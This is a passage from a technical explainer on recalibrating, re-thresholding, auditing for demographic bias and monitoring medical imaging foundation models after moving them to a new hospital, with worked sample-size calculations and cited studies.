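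Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, divides all the log odds by the same number. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero and stays at 0.5, so the method can't correct for a change in prevalence. Godau and colleagues added an intercept, which they fitted on the original labelled images after reweighting them to the new prevalence. This kept the calibration error close to zero and cut the share of wrong decisions by 25% on average. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* also found that a correction for prevalence helped where temperature scaling was not enough. In that study, 74% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52% of the test cases.

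#### When the slope is wrong too

If a model is overconfident about new patients, its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, and the hospital needs a slope below 1 to correct them. The slope can't be estimated from prevalence, so the hospital needs local labels. The table shows roughly how precise the estimates would be if the prevalence were 5%, the AUROC were 0.90 and the scores followed bell curves of equal width. The errors are the limits of 95% intervals.

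| Randomly chosen patients | Expected number with the disease | Error in the odds, fitting the intercept only | Error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Up to a factor of 2.1 | ± 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | Up to a factor of 1.4 | ± 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 100 | Up to a factor of 1.3 | ± 0.15 |

With ten diseased patients, the estimate of a slope whose true value is 1 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. A hospital with fewer than about 50 such patients is probably better off setting the intercept from an estimate of prevalence and leaving the slope unchanged. Searching for diseased patients makes estimating the slope less work, because choosing patients by diagnosis distorts only the intercept.

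Adjusting the intercept alone can correct much of the error in a model's probabilities. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a model that uses ECGs rather than images on 45,878 patients at a new hospital. Its average predicted probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5.1% of the patients had it. The model was almost as far off on test patients from its original hospital, so moving it had not caused the problem. Shifting the intercepts using the published training prevalences, without any local labels, largely corrected the probabilities. However, the slopes for the 11 individual heart conditions ranged from 0.56 to 1.36, so a shift alone could not be enough for some conditions.

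#### Resetting the threshold

The labels a hospital needs to set a new threshold depend on whether it has a target specificity or a target sensitivity. For a target specificity, it needs healthy patients, who are plentiful. If the disease is rare, it can even use unlabelled patients, since nearly all of them are healthy. For a target sensitivity, it needs diseased patients, and if it has only ten, the threshold that catches nine of them depends on a single patient's score.

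*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends that a new site freeze the model and the image preparation, recalibrate on one group of patients, and choose a threshold that meets a sensitivity target set beforehand. The site should then test the result once on a separate group.

Neither changing the threshold nor recalibrating can repair a model that ranks the new patients badly. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model trained on the Indian APTOS collection and tested on the French MESSIDOR-2. It classified 86% of the French photographs as free of disease. The best threshold for referring a patient fell from 0.187 to 0.007, but even at the new threshold sensitivity was only 67.6% and specificity 77.7%. Recalibrating with French labels recovered about a third of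 the lost agreement with the reference grades.

### Severity and competing diagnoses

Sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. Suppose a model detects 95% of large effusions and 60% of small ones. Its sensitivity is 88% on a ward where 80% of effusions are large, but 70.5% at an outpatient clinic where 30% are large.

A model's specificity depends on which other conditions are common among patients without the disease. If a model correctly rules out the disease in 95% of patients with normal lungs but only 75% of those with pneumonia or scarring, its specificity is 93% at a hospital where 90% of patients without the disease have normal lungs, and 83% at one where 40% do. The 45-image tuberculosis classifier could lose specificity this way at a chest clinic, where many patients without tuberculosis have other lung diseases.

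These changes usually come with a change in prevalence, since a specialist centre tends to see both more disease and more advanced disease. The intercept formula assumes that diseased patients look the same at both sites, and that healthy patients do too, so it can be wrong even when the hospital knows the prevalence exactly. If the hospital records severity and the main competing diagnoses in the test set, it can reweight the results to another clinic's mix of patients, as in the calculations above.

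### Age, sex and race

Unequal accuracy was a problem before foundation models. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that conventional classifiers were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if they came from underserved groups.

#### The audit of the chest radiograph model

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited the chest radiograph model behind the 45-image result. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* attributes that model to Google researchers. Glocker's team used 127,118 radiographs of 42,884 patients from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They trained a linear classifier and two small networks on the model's embeddings, and compared these with a conventional network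 that was first trained on everyday photographs and then had all its weights adjusted to the same training images.

The researchers resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease, and set each classifier's threshold so that the overall false alarm rate was 20%. Their main measure was sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. For pleural effusion, this measure was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than each classifier's average across groups. For the label "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for female patients. If sensitivity averaged 80%, for example, the measure would be 0.60, and an 11% drop would reduce it to about 0.53. The conventional network showed smaller differences between groups and was more accurate overall.

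The foundation model's embeddings also differed more between groups. In the three directions that mainly reflected disease, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex or race showed a significant difference, compared with 4 of 12 for the conventional network.

This is good evidence that the classifiers were less accurate for some groups, but it doesn't show that pretraining caused the gaps. Glocker and colleagues could train the whole conventional network on Stanford's images, but they had to keep the foundation model fixed because its developers had not released its weights. They accept that this may explain part of the difference. They also could not trace the source of the bias, although more than 700,000 of the pretraining radiographs came from India.

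The audit is a reason not to assume that the 45-image classifier works equally well for all patients. It doesn't measure how well that classifier works for women or Black patients, because it used 76,205 training radiographs and did not include tuberculosis. The developers do not appear to have published a reply.

#### Does it matter that embeddings reveal race?

A model could use a patient's apparent race or sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 conventional networks on chest radiographs from one Boston hospital. Networks whose features contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between demographic groups. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82.

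In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues got a different result with linear probes trained on fixed embeddings from the same hospital. They removed everything in the embeddings that linearly predicted a given characteristic, then retrained the probes. Across six foundation models, a classifier could tell Black from white patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing this information lowered the AUROC for chest findings by only 0.0015 and left the gap between racial groups almost unchanged (0.070, down from 0.071).

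The two results can both be true. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, which can learn new shortcuts, and measured errors at a threshold. Kim and colleagues kept the foundation models fixed and mainly measured AUROC. Part of the racial gap Kim and colleagues found is probably due to chance, because they compared the best and worst of four groups, some of them small. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767. At a fixed threshold, however, specificity differed by 14 to 17 percentage points between age groups and between racial groups, so a hospital should check error rates at the threshold it uses as well as AUROC.

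Changing the adaptation method doesn't reliably close the performance gaps between patient groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained three kinds of classifier on the fixed model Rad-DINO. The most elaborate, which combined features from four of the model's layers, had an AUROC of 0.944 for effusion, compared with 0.908 for a linear classifier. It narrowed some gaps and widened others. Features from early layers alone revealed the least about race but produced the largest gaps.

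Changing the starting model may not help either. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, the gaps in accuracy by age and sex were similar for every model tested. A small gap can also mean that a model is equally poor for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps in several general and medical models whose reports were much worse than those of the best models.

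#### Models that match specialists on average

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero, a model trained on radiographs and their reports, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero's AUROC was 0.938 for effusion and above 0.91 for two other findings, and its overall performance was comparable to the radiologists' or better. But for all three findings, the share of cases it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed.

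The reported certainty is far too high. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹³¹, which a test set of 666 images cannot support. This value probably comes from treating random resamples as separate observations. About 5% of the images in the full CheXpert collection are of Black patients. At that rate, the test set would have about 36 images of Black patients, and only some of them would show any given finding.

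In a larger test on 39,053 Spanish radiographs, the share of cases missed also differed between patient groups. The gap between women and men was more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was more than 20 points for 45. The largest gaps come from few cases, such as the 24-point difference between the sexes for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images.

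General multimodal models can also react to what the prompt says about the patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each repeated with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy. There were none when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, although that doesn't prove the models treat the groups equally. Newer versions have replaced these models, but a hospital can run the same test on its own model by changing only the stated race or sex.

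#### Fairness at another hospital

In Yang and colleagues' 2024 study, several training methods reduced the gaps between demographic groups at the original hospital with little loss of AUROC, but those improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and demographic characteristic the researchers compared, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

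One network trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's fairness test from another site. When there were several acceptable models and no data from the new site, choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original site.

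### Subgroups when labels are scarce

Adapting with fewer labels can widen the gaps. In *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned RETFound to detect diabetic retinopathy in Brazilian patients. The counts below are calculated from the size of their dataset.

| Training images | AUROC | Gap between the best and worst age groups |
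|---|---|---|
| About 850 | 0.917 | 7.5 points |
| About 640 | 0.865 | 16.4 points |
| About 420 | 0.813 | 13.9 points |
| About 210 | 0.689 | 24 points |
| About 85 | 0.536 | 8.8 points |

The gap between age groups narrowed at 85 images only because the model was close to guessing for everyone. The example hospital has almost the same number, 80, so this poor performance is another reason to try a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model. The trend in the age gap is uncertain because some age groups were small and the random choice of training images could have left them out. The gap between the sexes showed no such trend and never exceeded 4.1 points.

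It is also unclear which patients a hospital should label. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chest radiograph model to detect an enlarged heart, using patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture. With 100 positive examples, average precision on patients of all ages was 0.538 after training on the mixture, 0.596 after training on only younger patients and about 0.64 after training on only older patients. With 500, training on a single age group gave no significant advantage.

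On retinal photographs, training on a mixture of ages gave significantly better results than training on older patients alone with 300 positive examples, but not with 100 or 400. The confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs, so some of these inconsistencies may be due to chance. The results give a hospital no good reason to exclude an age group it intends to diagnose.

#### Why a hundred patients cannot show that a model is fair

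If 10% of patients have the disease and 10% belong to a minority, a random sample of 100 will contain one minority patient with the disease on average, assuming the disease is equally common in both groups. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none. The table shows what larger samples could establish about sensitivity in that minority.

| Random sample | Diseased minority patients expected | Example result | 95% interval for sensitivity |
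|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 of 1 detected | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 of 10 detected | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 45 of 50 detected | 78% to 97% |
| 13,900 | 139 | 125 of 139 detected | About 85% to 95% |

Detecting a difference between groups also takes many patients. If sensitivity were 90% in the majority and 80% in the minority, the hospital would need about 13,300 randomly chosen patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A small study that finds no significant gap therefore provides almost no evidence that the model is fair.

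#### Pooling and targeted sampling

Hospitals can pool their test results. Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each would together have about 100 diseased minority patients, enough to detect a serious gap that they all share. But the pooled average could hide a large gap that exists at only one hospital, as the moves between Stanford and Boston suggest. Each hospital should therefore also report its own result.

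Targeted sampling is usually more practical for a single hospital. The hospital can search laboratory or surgical records for 50 minority patients with the disease and measure sensitivity on them, instead of labelling 5,000 random patients. As with any enriched sample, the measured sensitivity depends on how the hospital found the patients, and the sample can't give the positive predictive value directly.

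A hospital can add minority patients to its training set or give the existing ones more weight. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) warns that when one group makes up about 90% of the data and another about 4%, ordinary LoRA tends to favour the majority, because the majority dominates the training error. It proposes a penalty for differences in accuracy between groups. With 80 images, a 4% minority would have about three. Both the penalty and any extra weight would then mostly reflect the peculiarities of those three images, so adding minority patients would help more than changing the training method.

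### Evidence from deployment

A model can rank patients well and still have the wrong threshold from the first day of use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran a model on new patients at two screening services. Initially, the model recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Both of the model's rates were above the study's targets.

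After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds. The model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10% at the two services, compared with 4.7% at both for the human readers. The model's AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study. It finished reading a scan a median of 18 minutes after the examination, compared with about two days for the first human reader.

The researchers could act quickly because they could count recalls without waiting for cancer diagnoses. But a suitable recall rate doesn't show that the model still finds the cancers, and some missed cancers are diagnosed only months or years later.

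Foundation models have been studied much less in clinical use. In a non-exhaustive search of diabetes care studies published up to December 2025, Kishore and Navaneethan found almost no external or prospective validation of retinal foundation models, and no randomized trial of any foundation model in a diabetes clinic. By contrast, a prospective trial supported the 2018 US authorization of IDx-DR, a conventional system that detects diabetic retinopathy. That trial provides little evidence about a model that a hospital adapts with a hundred labels.

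### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital's mix of patients changes with the seasons, new treatments and new referral rules. If general practitioners start referring patients earlier, for example, the hospital will see milder disease. A test from last year may then overstate the model's sensitivity today.

#### Small repeated audits

A hospital can have a radiologist label a small random sample of patients every month without seeing the model's output. It should sample flagged and unflagged patients separately, to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

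If the prevalence is 2% and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 16 of every 100 flagged patients will have the disease. If the hospital flags 100 patients a month, the number will vary by chance, falling between 9 and 23 in most months. A single month with 10 is therefore no reason for alarm, but several in a row would be.

Missed disease is much harder to monitor. Among 200 unflagged patients, the radiologist would expect to find fewer than one missed case. If none were found, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean about 13 missed cases for every 18 that the model finds, a sensitivity of 58%. The hospital can learn more by sampling extra patients with scores just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and giving them less weight in the calculation. It should also check laboratory results and later diagnoses for disease that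 the model missed.

Chance variation makes gradual change hard to see. If a screening service examines 500 women a week and 0.8% have cancer, it will see an average of four cancers a week, but between one and eight in most weeks. The breast screening study also found large week-to-week variation and reported that this makes drift hard to detect.

#### Drift detection without labels

Software can also detect changes without labels by comparing new images, embeddings or scores with those from the original test. This can quickly reveal a new scanner, a different age mix or a sudden rise in alarms. It can't show whether the model has become less accurate, because measuring accuracy requires the correct diagnoses.

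A model's alarm rate can stay steady while its alarms become much less reliable. At 20% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 26% of patients, and 69% of its alarms are correct. If prevalence fell to 10% and specificity to 81% while sensitivity stayed the same, it would still flag 26%, but only about 35% of its alarms would be correct. A change in labelling convention can also go unnoticed, because the images may look the same as before.

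An influx of younger patients would change the embeddings and could trigger a warning even if the model worked just as well for them. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* explains that correcting a model after such a change generally requires assumptions about what has changed. A warning is therefore best treated as a reason to do the next labelled audit sooner.

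If the model still ranks patients well in the audit, the hospital can recalibrate it or move the threshold. If the ranking has got worse, the hospital should stop relying on the model for the affected patients until a replacement passes its tests. If the model is a commercial product, the manufacturer may have to make the change. In either case, the hospital needs newly labelled patients to test the corrected model.
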